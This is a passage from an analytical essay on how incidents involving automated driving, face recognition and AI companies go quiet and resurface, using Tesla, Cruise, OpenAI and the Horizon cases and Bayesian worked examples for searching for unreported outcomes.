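Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* argues that details of a crash on a public road should rarely, if ever, be confidential, although some technical information may deserve protection. NHTSA responds that federal law forbids it to release confidential business information, even to state governments. These positions are fairly close, because a company could remove a sensitive technical detail without withholding its whole account, and NHTSA already asks for narrow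 confidentiality claims in its order.

### Late crash reports

On 19 August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Tesla was reporting crashes on time. The opening document, NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025), covers an estimated 2.6 million vehicles. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. That October, the agency sent Tesla a formal request for information, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), which says that numerous reports arrived several months or more after the crashes. In October 2026, Electrek still described Tesla as under investigation over its reporting.

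A data fault is a plausible explanation, and late reports alone do not show that Tesla meant to hide anything. But late reports make a search of the public file less reliable, because F(t), the share of eventual reports that have appeared, rises more slowly than the five-day deadline suggests. One of the nine crashes that Electrek matched, in Vineland, New Jersey, was missing from the federal data when Electrek first looked and appeared in the next release. Until then, its absence would have wrongly suggested that driver assistance played no part.

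A report can also come long after a crash without being late, because the five days begin when the company learns of the crash, which some companies do sooner than others. Consumer Reports cites two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise. Ford learned of the first, in San Antonio, two weeks afterwards from a social media post, and of the second, in Philadelphia, a month later from federal investigators. Its cars sent the company some data for developing BlueCruise, but Ford had not designed that system to detect crashes.

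Tesla collects much more data from its cars, which may be one reason it files so many reports. But Senator Markey's office wrote in a 2026 letter that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends the data, and that this has reportedly happened in several fatal crashes. If so, automatic reporting may miss some of the worst crashes, whereas US police files mainly miss minor ones. Manufacturers often learn of a death in other ways, such as from a lawsuit or a call from investigators, so many of these crashes should still be reported eventually.

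### What "no comment" implies

When a journalist asks whether an AI system caused an injury and the company declines to comment, many readers take that as a sign of guilt. *The Epistemic Weight of Silence* (Young, Madsen and Yousefi, 2023) explains when this inference is reasonable. Its example is a person who says nothing when their partner accuses them of an affair. Whether innocent or guilty, the person would want to deny it, but a guilty person would have to lie to do so and may not want to, so silence is more likely from the guilty.

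Their model assumes that people with no strong bias say what they believe. Strongly biased people tell the truth when it suits them. Otherwise, they lie if the risk is small and stay silent if it is large. People who don't know the truth stay silent too, unless they are biased and can invent an answer without much risk. Silence is therefore strong evidence only if the source would like to deny the claim, knows whether it is true and has good reason not to lie.

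The table applies the model to a company whose AI system may have caused an injury, starting from a probability of 0.4 that it did. The inputs are illustrative. The company has a 0.8 probability of being strongly biased, of preferring a denial to an admission, and of facing a high penalty for lying. An informed spokesperson has a 0.8 probability of knowing the truth, and an uninformed one 0.2. The last row adds a rule, not in the original model, that the company refuses to discuss 90% of incidents, whatever happened.

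| Situation | Chance of silence if the system caused the injury | Chance of silence if it did not | Probability that it did, after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed spokesperson | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| Uninformed spokesperson | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Informed spokesperson, company usually refuses to comment | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.41 |

In the first row, silence is about twice as likely if the system was at fault, so silence raises the probability of fault from 0.40 to 0.59. A spokesperson who doesn't know what happened would probably say nothing in either case. A general policy of refusing to comment has a similar effect, even if the spokesperson does know.

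Young and colleagues ran two studies to test whether people reason this way. In the first, 325 British adults read eight short conversations in which a politician ignored a question about the effects of a tax reform. The politician was either the finance minister or a junior member of parliament with no role in finance. The question came either in parliament, where lying was illegal, or from a journalist in the street. The question was either whether the reform had made the nation richer, which the politician would like to confirm, or whether it had increased the nation's debt, which the politician would like to deny.

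Participants tended to infer that the answer was the one the politician would not have wanted to give. They drew stronger conclusions when the silent politician was the minister and when the question came in parliament. A separate group of 49 people estimated how biased, well informed and constrained such politicians would be. With those estimates as inputs, the model's predictions accounted for 98% of the variation between the average answers in the eight situations. Individual answers varied more than these averages.

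The second study kept the question the same and changed the source. A programming error ejected some participants at random, so the researchers collected 939 answers instead of the expected 1,696. They had registered the study in advance with an earlier version of the model, and they acknowledge that the study is weaker support for the current version. They report that the two studies together suggest people interpret silence as the model predicts. Neither study tested whether people's conclusions about a silent source are correct.

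Companies have ordinary legal reasons to say nothing, most of which apply whether or not their system was at fault. If a victim sues, their lawyers can usually use the company's public statements as evidence against it. Liability insurance often forbids a company to admit fault without the insurer's consent. Privacy law may prevent a company from discussing a user's conversations or injuries, and the company may have promised confidentiality in a settlement. Companies that take part in a National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation also need the agency's permission to release information about it. In April 2018 the NTSB removed Tesla from the investigation of Walter Huang's fatal crash because Tesla had published details without permission.

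Securities law can also give cautious lawyers a reason to prefer silence to an incomplete statement. Allmendinger and colleagues explain that investors cannot sue under the main anti-fraud rule over a pure omission, even if the company should have disclosed the information, though the SEC can still act. But a company can mislead investors if it describes a risk as merely possible after it has happened. The SEC has settled charges of this kind with Facebook, the education company Pearson and Altaba, formerly Yahoo.

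Legal risk is a weaker excuse for not announcing a repair. US federal courts generally do not let a plaintiff use a later repair to prove that the original product was defective. A company worried that explaining the repair would reveal too much could still announce the repair without describing the failure in detail.

A company's "no comment" is most informative when the company rarely gives one. Electrek accuses Tesla of publishing details when they favour its software, and cites a fatal crash in Katy, Texas, in which Tesla could point out that the driver had overridden the system. That single example doesn't establish a pattern. But suppose a company's record showed that it publicly cleared itself in 80% of the cases where its system was not at fault, and in none of the cases where its system was at fault. If the initial probability that its system was at fault in a new incident were 0.4,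 the company's silence would raise it to 0.77.

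## Incidents that resurfaced, and what brought them back

An incident can return to the news long after it seems finished, when a court, an official or a journalist obtains something that only a few people had seen. In the six cases below, the return took between three weeks and 15 years. Two are car crashes that were public from the start, but outsiders did not know how the cars had behaved. Two others, both at OpenAI, had no initial public report, so nobody outside the company could have looked for a follow-up.

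### The Tesla crash in Key Largo

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot was on and limited the car to 45 miles per hour on that kind of road, but McGee was pressing the accelerator and going 62. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, pushing it into the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

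McGee gave the first account. He told the police that he had looked down for his phone and run the stop sign, and he mentioned "cruise control", according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). Nothing he said was false, but he could not have known what the car had detected while he was looking at the floor.

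The car had a record of that. After a crash, a Tesla's Autopilot computer packages its data into a "snapshot" and uploads it to the company. Tesla can turn a snapshot into an "augmented" video, which shows what the system detected and its planned path.

*Paint It Black* (Kushner, 2026) describes how the police tried to get this record. Corporal David Riso of the Florida Highway Patrol removed the car's computers and, in June 2019, took them to a technician at a Tesla service centre. One of Tesla's lawyers had put the two in touch. The technician, who normally dealt with damaged batteries and had no forensic training, told Riso that the file was corrupted. Tesla gave Riso the car's phone log and a video from one camera. He closed the case more than a year after the crash, and in his final report he thanked the lawyer for "important evidence".

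Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla in April 2021 and Angulo sued in August 2022, so a search for follow-up would have found something after two years. The snapshot took much longer to surface. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), the plaintiffs began asking for crash data and the augmented video in May 2023. Tesla searched its servers under two identifiers, one for the car's Autopilot computer and one for the trip. It found no snapshot under either and concluded that the car had never sent one.

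Tesla reached the wrong conclusion by arguing from silence. It assumed that its index would show any snapshot it had received. It repeated in court that it had nothing more to hand over, and after hearings in March and May 2024 the dispute seemed to be finished.

That August, the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Highway Patrol, which had kept them for five years. Both sides inspected them on 30 October. Tesla recovered some more log data but not the snapshot. The plaintiffs' experts recovered the entire snapshot, along with evidence that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash. Tesla then acknowledged that the snapshot had been on its servers all along.

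A hobbyist known online as greentheonly, who had spent years taking Autopilot computers apart, found the data. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that Tesla had proposed switching the computer on to see what it held. He objected because starting it could overwrite the data. He worked from a forensic copy, and in a Starbucks near Miami airport he found the data within minutes, marked for deletion. Over the next few days he made the augmented video himself.

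#### Whether Tesla hid the data

The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the snapshot and trying to destroy it. They asked Judge Beth Bloom to decide the whole case in their favour as a punishment, or at least to rule that Autopilot was defective. She refused both requests in April 2025 because she found too little evidence that Tesla had withheld or destroyed anything on purpose, and she noted that the plaintiffs had the data three months before trial. But she called the failure negligent and ordered Tesla to pay what the search had cost the plaintiffs.

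Some of the evidence is hard to reconcile with a simple search error. The technician had sworn that he never powered up the Autopilot computer in 2019. Thadani and Siddiqui report that Tesla withdrew his account after finding evidence that the computer had transmitted data during the inspection. According to Kushner, Tesla's Autopilot manager testified that somebody at the company had probably deleted its copy of the snapshot, most likely in a large batch of files. This testimony seems to conflict with the finding that Tesla had the data throughout.

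Tesla's lawyer called the company "clumsy" and argued that it had no motive to hide a record that helped its case, because the video showed that an attentive driver could have stopped. This is a reasonable point about the video, but it does not explain the technician's sworn statement. The OECD monitor's entry on the crash says that Tesla "withheld critical crash data", which goes further than Bloom's order did. Someone relying on that summary would probably think a court had found a cover-up.

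#### What the snapshot changed

Before the recovery, the public record showed a distracted driver. Afterwards it also showed that the car had detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian. In the video played to the jury, the car detects a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At 62 miles per hour, it would reach them in just under two seconds and about 1.3 seconds, respectively. The car gave no audible warning of either and did not brake. Autopilot shut itself off with a visual alert 1.65 seconds before the impact.

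The families argued from this that a car that could detect the hazard should have warned the driver. In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) replied that the detections came from a "shadow mode", which gathered data for future features and could not brake or steer the car. It said that automatic braking in 2019 was designed to respond to the rear of a vehicle in the same lane, and that braking for objects elsewhere would have caused false alarms. It added that none of the top-rated cars of that year could have avoided the crash. One of the families' experts had stopped short of saying that the emergency brakes should have come on.

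The snapshot could show what the car had detected, but the jury needed other evidence to judge what a safe car should have done. The owner's manual said that Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet Tesla let drivers use it on roads like this one. McGee had received 23 "strikeouts", temporary lockouts for inattention, in the three months he had owned the car. He often cleared them by shifting into park and back into drive.

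On 1 August 2025, the jury held McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla’s “Nuclear” Verdict* gives the compensation as $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla's share of those sums was $19.5 million and $23.1 million. The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which brought its total to about $243 million.

The dispute over the data may have raised that figure. Tesla complained that three witnesses had testified only about that dispute. It pointed out that the judge had ruled the issue irrelevant to punitive damages but still let the plaintiffs argue in closing that it showed "consciousness of guilt". One of the plaintiffs' experts later told the press she thought the jury had awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up. The size of the award is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous the jury thought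 Autopilot was.

In February 2026, Bloom refused to set the verdict aside, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). She also found no new arguments in Tesla's request (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida.

Several groups filed briefs on Tesla's side on 9 July:

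- Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to justify punishment.
- A coalition of business groups objects that the verdict would oblige car makers to adopt features that were not standard, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).
- Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation, as Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports. That limit would be about $128 million.

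The Chamber's page lists the appeal as pending, so the damages and even the finding against Tesla could still change. The appeal is much less likely to change the record of what the car detected.

#### How easily the data could have stayed hidden

The families turned down a confidential settlement because they wanted the public to know what had happened. Before the trial, Tesla turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Kushner. If either side had accepted, there would have been no trial at which to show the video. Most of Tesla's other Autopilot cases have not gone to trial.

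The police also had to keep the computers, the data had to survive the 2019 inspection, the families had to sustain a long lawsuit, and their lawyers had to find someone who could read the files. If each of these four steps and the failure to settle had a 70% chance, the chance of all five happening was only 17%. The odds may be worse now. Greentheonly says Tesla has since tightened access to its cars' data, and that he could not recover a snapshot from a similar crash today.

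### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The collision threw the woman into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

In its first public account, Cruise blamed the other driver and said its car had braked hard. It did not mention the dragging, and the video it showed journalists ended before the dragging began. Cruise met state and federal officials the next day. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, later found that staff had tried to play the full video in these meetings but sometimes had connection problems. The firm also found that staff had not described the dragging aloud. More than 100 employees already knew about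 the dragging when the meetings took place.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had not seen the end of the video and had heard about the dragging from another agency. It requested the full recording and received it on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, and the dragging became widely known that day, 22 days after the crash.

The full video showed that the robotaxi had worsened the woman's injuries after it had stopped, though it did not clear the driver who fled. The video also exposed a problem with Cruise's reporting, and in November 2024 the company admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following month.

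Cruise's case is the shortest of the six because the company needed a state permit to operate. The department could demand the video and punish Cruise without first winning a lawsuit. In Florida, Riso had the Autopilot computer within weeks of the crash, but he depended on Tesla to read its data.

### Arrests after a face match

In 2021, police in St. Louis arrested Christopher Gatlin for an attack on a security guard at a train station. Face-recognition software had returned him as a possible match for a poor-quality surveillance image. Gatlin spent more than a year in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges in March 2024.

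To outsiders, it looked like an ordinary arrest in which a victim had picked the suspect from a set of photographs. The public did not learn about the software's part in it until January 2025, when The Washington Post published an investigation based on records from police departments around the country. Body-camera footage showed a detective steering the victim, a guard who had suffered a brain injury, towards Gatlin's photograph. The later evidence changed the apparent reason for the arrest and weakened the identification that had seemed to confirm it.

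This silence of more than three years did not require a confidential settlement. In an earlier investigation, the Post found that police often left face recognition out of their reports, writing for example that they had identified a suspect "through investigative means". A reporter reading such a report would have had no reason to treat the arrest as an AI incident. An incident database that relies on news stories would have missed it too.

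Detroit police arrested Michael Oliver in July 2019 after a false match, and a judge dismissed the case within a few months. Hardly anybody outside the case knew about it. In June 2020, Robert Williams's wrongful arrest by the same police force became national news, and about two weeks later the *Detroit Free Press* reported what had happened to Oliver. Nothing about Oliver's case had changed, but the Williams case gave journalists a reason to be interested in it.

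### Two events inside OpenAI

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of the company's technology from an online forum where employees discussed it. OpenAI told its staff at a meeting that April and informed its board, but not the public or the FBI. *The New York Times* revealed the intrusion in July 2024, after interviewing people who knew about it.

OpenAI's executives reportedly stayed silent because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and because they believed he was a private individual without ties to a foreign government. The *Times* also reported that he had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. The incident as reported was therefore less serious than the phrase "hidden security breach" suggests. But nobody outside OpenAI has published the evidence for either claim, and the account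 rests mainly on unnamed sources. It is the least well documented of the six cases.

The second event began in June 2025, when OpenAI banned a ChatGPT account whose user had described gun violence. Employees discussed whether to tell the Canadian police, and the company decided that the messages did not show an imminent and credible threat. On 10 February 2026, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI then contacted the police. *The Wall Street Journal* reported the ban and the discussion about ten days after the attack.

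Until the shooting, outsiders had nothing to follow up. Companies do not normally announce that they have banned an account for violent content, and privacy is a good reason not to. The first public accounts of the attack did not mention the ban either. It became known eight months after it happened, and the question changed from whether anybody could have noticed the danger to whether OpenAI should have reported what it had noticed. OpenAI also disclosed that the user had opened a second account, and said that under its revised rules it would have referred the first account to the police.

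This does not prove that a report would have prevented the deaths. The police might have lacked grounds to act. People can also easily overestimate how clear a warning was once they know the outcome, and outsiders cannot compare this account with the others OpenAI banned that led to no harm.

### Horizon, a comparison from ordinary software

The Post Office began introducing the Horizon accounting system in its British branches in 1999. Horizon was not AI, but it is one of the best-documented examples of a software failure that initially received little public attention. Faults in the system made money appear to be missing. The Post Office blamed the sub-postmasters who ran the branches, and courts convicted more than 900 of them of theft, false accounting and similar offences in cases that relied on Horizon data.

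Julie Wolstenholme, who ran a branch in Cleveleys, Lancashire, had complained about Horizon from the start. The Post Office ended her contract and sued her for the return of its equipment, and she counterclaimed. The court asked for an independent expert, and Jason Coyne, a computer specialist, examined records of her helpdesk calls. He concluded that many of the problems came from the system, not from her. In 2004 the Post Office settled with her on confidential terms before a trial could test his report.

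The Post Office kept blaming branch staff. In January 2007, it won about £26,000 from Lee Castleton, a sub-postmaster in Yorkshire, plus £321,000 in legal costs that bankrupted him. The trade magazine *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven sub-postmasters in May 2009, five years after Wolstenholme's settlement. Ten years later, in a case brought by 555 people, a High Court judge ruled that bugs in Horizon could and did cause false shortfalls.

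Coyne was an expert witness for the claimants in that case too. This time the Post Office settled a few days before the judge was due to give his ruling, but he published it anyway. The ruling helped sub-postmasters overturn their convictions. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 in April 2021, and Parliament passed a law in 2024 that cleared hundreds more.

The Cleveleys settlement resolved one person's claim but left the same software running in thousands of other branches. A fault in an AI model can affect even more people, since a developer may supply one model to millions of users. When a company settles a claim over such a fault, the lack of further news about the claimant is weak evidence about everyone else exposed to it.

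### What ended each silence

| Case | What stayed hidden | For how long | What ended the silence | What the later evidence changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key Largo crash | What the car had detected | 5½ years | Court discovery and an outside specialist | A jury put a third of the blame on Tesla |
| Cruise crash | The dragging | 22 days | A regulator | The robotaxi had added to the injuries |
| St. Louis arrest | The part played by face recognition | More than 3 years | Journalists' search of police records | The identification was unreliable from the start |
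| OpenAI intrusion | The whole event | About 15 months | Insiders who spoke to a journalist | Little is known beyond the event itself |
| OpenAI account ban | The ban and the decision not to tell the police | 8 months | A mass shooting, then press reports | The company had seen a possible warning |
| Horizon | An expert's finding against the system | 5 years to the first press investigation, 15 to the ruling | Other victims, journalists and a group lawsuit | Missing money could be a software error |

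Court discovery got furthest into a company's own records, but it was slow. In the Key Largo case, the first request for the data came two years into the lawsuit, and the data was recovered 17 months later. Discovery also depends on a plaintiff who knows what to ask for. Riso had learned from federal investigators that a Tesla transmits its data after a crash. A lawyer without that kind of knowledge might accept one video from one camera as a complete answer.

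Insiders are a less dependable source than people tend to assume. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, but it took a regulator to bring it out. OpenAI told its whole staff about the intrusion, but outsiders did not hear of it for over a year. Both silences were short compared with Horizon's, so having many witnesses may shorten a silence without preventing it.

Journalists can search only records that somebody made and kept. The Post could investigate face recognition because police departments are public bodies that must answer records requests. Reporters could not have used such a request to get OpenAI's discussion of the Tumbler Ridge account. When investigating private companies, they depend much more on sources, lawsuits and regulators.

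A second harm is the worst way for an incident to resurface, since it requires another victim, but it can be effective because it shows that what looked like a single complaint is part of a pattern. Wolstenholme's dispute could be explained as one branch's trouble with its computers, but that explanation became much less plausible once seven sub-postmasters had told similar stories.

The first accounts of both car crashes were more incomplete than false. McGee had dropped his phone and the Cruise robotaxi had braked, so checking those statements would have confirmed them. The accounts left out what the system did next, or what it had detected, and only the company could easily supply that information.

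### Why these cases cannot show how often it happens

These six cases show that serious matters can stay out of public view for years, even when the police, a court or a hundred employees have part of the evidence. They don't establish how common this is, because the sample excludes matters that are still hidden.

If hidden cases have a 50% chance of resurfacing, six resurfaced cases suggest about 12 in all, with six still hidden. If the chance is 1%, they suggest about 600, with 594 still hidden. The published stories would look the same either way, so nobody can work out which figure is nearer the truth by reading them more closely. The calculation also assumes that these six are the only cases that have resurfaced, but they are a selection of well-known ones.

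The lengths of the six silences are also misleading because, as with reporting delays, the slowest cases haven't resurfaced yet. Their average would therefore understate how long a typical silence lasts.

The comparison of what brought each incident back has a similar weakness. All six cases come from the United States, Canada or Britain, where courts, public-records laws and a large press can make documents public. Court discovery appears effective here partly because lawsuits that uncover something leave a detailed public record, and those that settle early leave almost none. In a country without comparable courts, the same kind of crash might never have made a list like this.

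Resurfaced cases can also create a bias in the other direction, making missing follow-up look more sinister than it is. People remember these cases because the later evidence was bad for somebody. If a journalist reopens an old incident and finds that the company repaired the fault and nobody else was hurt, there may be no story to publish.

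## How to check an incident that has gone quiet

The resurfaced cases can't tell anyone how likely one particular quiet incident is to be hiding something. For that, somebody has to search, and keep a record that lets other people judge what the search was worth. The steps are:

1. State the development to look for, such as a lawsuit or a recall.
2. List the places where it would have left a trace.
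3. Search those places under the names of the people, the product and the company.
4. Note the date and result of each search, including the empty ones.
5. Estimate the chance that each search would have found the development if it had happened.
6. State a dated conclusion, or abstain.

### What to look for

"Follow-up" is too vague to search for. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) categorises what happened after 1,060 incidents in the AIAAIC Repository, using a language model that was right on 87% of the actions in a sample that people had also labelled. The last column below is not from that study.

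| Development | Share of incidents | Who usually acts | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation | 33.7% | Regulators and other public bodies | Regulators' files |
| Lawsuit | 16.6% | People harmed and advocacy groups | Court dockets |
| Removal of content or recall | 11.4% | The company | Recall files, product change notes |
| Penalty | 10.8% | Regulators and other public bodies | Regulators' and courts' decisions |
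| Change to the AI's design | 10.6% | The company | Product change notes |
| Compensation | 6.1% | The company | Court dockets, if anybody sued |
| End of a product or feature | 4.4% | The company | Product change notes, archived web pages |

These shares are a reasonable starting point for a prior, but they can be too low or too high. Xiao and colleagues warn that private responses and undisclosed changes inside companies are hard to detect, so the figures for compensation and design changes are probably too low. The lawsuit figure may be too high for an incident that began with a news story, because some entries, such as authors' copyright claims, were lawsuits from the start.

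### Where to search, and what each place leaves out

**Court dockets** are the best place to find a lawsuit, but the searcher needs the right court. US federal dockets are on PACER, a paid service, while state courts have their own systems. A claim over a robot accident may be in a county court that no national search covers. A claim that the company paid before anybody sued won't appear on a docket.

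Judges' published opinions are easier to search but miss far more. In *Visible to the Court*, Yu and Hutson (2026) found 559 US federal opinions, filed between 2006 and April 2026, in which AI played a part in the dispute. In 217, someone had only used AI in the legal proceedings, for example to write a court document. Only 38 were mainly about harmful conduct. Many cases end before a judge considers the harm, because the dispute has to go to arbitration, the plaintiff can't show a concrete injury or a law shields the company. The study's search terms could also miss an opinion that referred only to an "algorithm".

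**Regulators' files** include investigations, recalls and penalties. The road-safety agency NHTSA publishes its vehicle investigations and recalls, and the Food and Drug Administration publishes recalls of medical devices. Agencies usually file these records by product and defect, so a search for the victim's name may find nothing. An empty result can also mean that the agency received a complaint but opened no investigation, or that the law keeps the file confidential.

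**Securities filings** cover legal proceedings, but only those of registered companies, and only if the claims are large enough to matter to investors. Companies also file current reports on important events that happen between their annual and quarterly reports. In 7,291 current reports, Allmendinger and colleagues found only 231 passages that disclosed a type of AI risk. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents in the study, so a searcher is unlikely to find a given incident in a filing.

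A small story is most likely to continue in local news. Atherton and McGregor advise the AI Incident Database's editors to check local outlets and regulators, and to search using non-English terms, when they can, to counter the bias toward well-publicised English-language cases. Even a complete newspaper archive contains only what reporters learned and chose to print.

**Product change notes**, such as release notes and help pages, can show when a company changed a system, but they often leave out the reason. Xiao and colleagues point out that companies don't have to explain why they discontinue a feature, and that a similar one may come back in another form.

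The choice of names can determine whether a search in any of these places finds anything. Megan Garcia's lawsuit over her son's death names Character Technologies, the legal name of Character.AI, and US federal courts normally identify children only by their initials. A searcher should therefore try legal names, former names, parent companies and relatives. The searcher can keep the names of private individuals in their own notes, since Atherton and McGregor prefer not to name a victim in the database when the name adds nothing to the account.

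### A worked example

Suppose a delivery robot knocks down a cyclist in an American city in March 2023, breaking his wrist, and a local television station reports it once. In September 2026, somebody searches for a lawsuit and finds none. In many states an injured person has two or three years to sue, so the same result in 2024 would have shown much less. Mengesha and colleagues allow three months for late reports when they count new incidents, but outcomes can take years.

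There are three possible endings:

- nothing further happened, with a prior probability of 0.70;
- there was a public consequence, such as a lawsuit or a regulator's order, with a prior of 0.20;
- the company paid the cyclist in a private settlement, with a prior of 0.10.

The second figure is close to the share of incidents with lawsuits in Xiao and colleagues' data. The third is a guess. The searcher makes three independent searches and finds nothing.

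| Search | Chance of finding a public consequence | Chance of finding a private settlement | Nothing further | Public consequence | Private settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before searching | – | – | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Court dockets, 7 September | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Regulators' and city files, 9 September | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Local news, 10 September | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

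The calculation extends the earlier formula to three endings. It multiplies the prior of each ending by the chance that all three searches would miss it:

- nothing further: 0.70 × 1 = 0.700
- public consequence: 0.20 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.042
- private settlement: 0.10 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.081

These add up to 0.823, and dividing each by that total gives the last row of the table.

The searches have made it more likely that nothing further happened. But they have hardly changed the probability of a private settlement, which was half as likely as a public consequence at the start and is now about twice as likely as one. The searches were a good way to find a lawsuit but not a private payment, so finding no lawsuit doesn't show that no one was paid. A fourth search like the third would lower the probability of a settlement only to 0.09. Calling the cyclist might reveal more, if he is free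 to answer.

The result also depends on the priors. The table below uses the same three empty searches with four different starting points.

| First report | Prior: nothing / public / private | After the searches: nothing / public / private |
|---|---|---|
| A bruise, no complaint | 0.90 / 0.07 / 0.03 | 0.96 / 0.02 / 0.03 |
| A broken wrist, as above | 0.70 / 0.20 / 0.10 | 0.85 / 0.05 / 0.10 |
| A broken wrist, regulator asking questions | 0.50 / 0.40 / 0.10 | 0.75 / 0.13 / 0.12 |
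| A grave injury, lawyer already hired | 0.30 / 0.40 / 0.30 | 0.48 / 0.13 / 0.39 |

The searches multiply the odds of a private settlement relative to a public consequence by about 3.9, whatever the priors. In the last row, the probability of a settlement rises from 0.30 to 0.39 because the searches have ruled out most of the cases with a public consequence. The probability that nothing further happened is still slightly below one half.

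### When a search is worse than it looks

Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014), in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, used the same arithmetic to help find an airliner that crashed in the Atlantic in 2009. For each failed search, they reduced the probability of every location according to how likely the search was to have found the wreck there. Because detection estimates had tended to be optimistic in past searches, they capped each sensor's detection probability at 0.9. Aircraft and ships had also spent almost six days looking for floating debris without finding any, and the researchers assigned a 0.7 probability that this search had been ineffective for some unknown reason.

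Ships had listened for the locator beacons on the plane's two flight recorders. The chance of detecting at least one beacon within range was 0.92 if the beacons survived or failed independently, and 0.72 if they shared the same fate. Stone and colleagues gave more weight to the second possibility and used 0.77. In fact both beacons had probably failed, and the wreck lay in an area the ships had already covered. Because the researchers doubted the beacons, they had also drawn a map that assumed both had failed, and the wreck was in a high-probability area of that map. A new search in 2011 found the wreck within a week. *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014), a comment on the paper, points out that searchers who had ruled out the area as already searched would not have found the plane.

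Searches for an AI incident can fail together too, for instance if the first article misspelled the cyclist's name or named the wrong robot company. If there is a 30% chance that such an error made all three searches useless, the chance of missing a public consequence rises from 0.21 to 0.45. The final probabilities are then 0.80 for nothing further and 0.10 for each of the other endings, which makes a public consequence twice as likely as in the first calculation.

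You can check an estimate by running the same search on incidents whose outcomes are already known. If the search finds five of ten known lawsuits over similar accidents, 0.5 is a reasonable estimate of the chance that it would find a lawsuit if there were one. The true figure is probably a little lower, because known lawsuits are easier to find. This test works badly for private settlements because so few are known.

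### Signs of a hidden ending

Sometimes a search finds no outcome but does find something odd.

| Sign | What it may mean | An innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The parties end a lawsuit shortly before trial | A confidential settlement | The judge excluded the plaintiff's main expert, and the plaintiff gave up |
| The company changes the product without explanation | A quiet repair, or a condition of a settlement | The change was part of a routine update |
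| A victim who used to give interviews stops | A non-disclosure agreement | The victim is tired of the subject, or a lawyer advised silence |
| An agency withholds records because of an open investigation | A regulator is examining the incident | The investigation concerns another accident with the same product |
| The company deletes its statement about the incident | It no longer stands by its account | It redesigned its website |

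A late dismissal is the strongest of these signs of a settlement, particularly if it bars the plaintiff from suing again. A plaintiff who has paid for years of preparation seldom drops a claim for nothing just before trial. But the dismissal is little evidence of whether the AI system was at fault.

An unexplained product change is weaker evidence. Suppose the robot company slowed its robots down two months after the accident. That change might have a 30% chance of appearing after a public consequence or a private settlement, and a 10% chance if nothing further happened. It would then raise the probability of a settlement from 0.10, the figure after the three searches, to 0.23, but the probability that nothing further happened would still be 0.65. If the company changes its robots' speed so often that the chance is 30% whatever happened after the accident, the change is not evidence for any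 of these outcomes.

Several signs together can also be weaker than they seem. A lawyer's advice before a trial could explain both a victim's silence and a deleted post, so a searcher shouldn't count the two as independent evidence of a settlement.

### Wording for an unresolved entry

Since AI Incident Database entries don't record empty searches, three labels would separate the cases that readers now have to guess at:

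- **Closed, no further harm found.** "[Source] reported on [date] that [outcome]. A search of [places] on [date] found no further harm."
- **No follow-up found as of [date].** "Searches of [places] found no later lawsuit, investigation or repair. They could not rule out [ending], such as a private settlement."
- **Not searched.** "Nobody has recorded a search for later developments."

The first label should require positive evidence of how the matter ended, such as a judgment or an investigation report. A company's statement could be enough for a minor fault if the entry attributes the claim to the company. The AI Incident Database defines a full official response as one that covers what happened, why it happened, and what the organisation has done or will do to repair the harm and prevent a repeat. The security-robot company's official report fell short of this because it gave few details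 about prevention.

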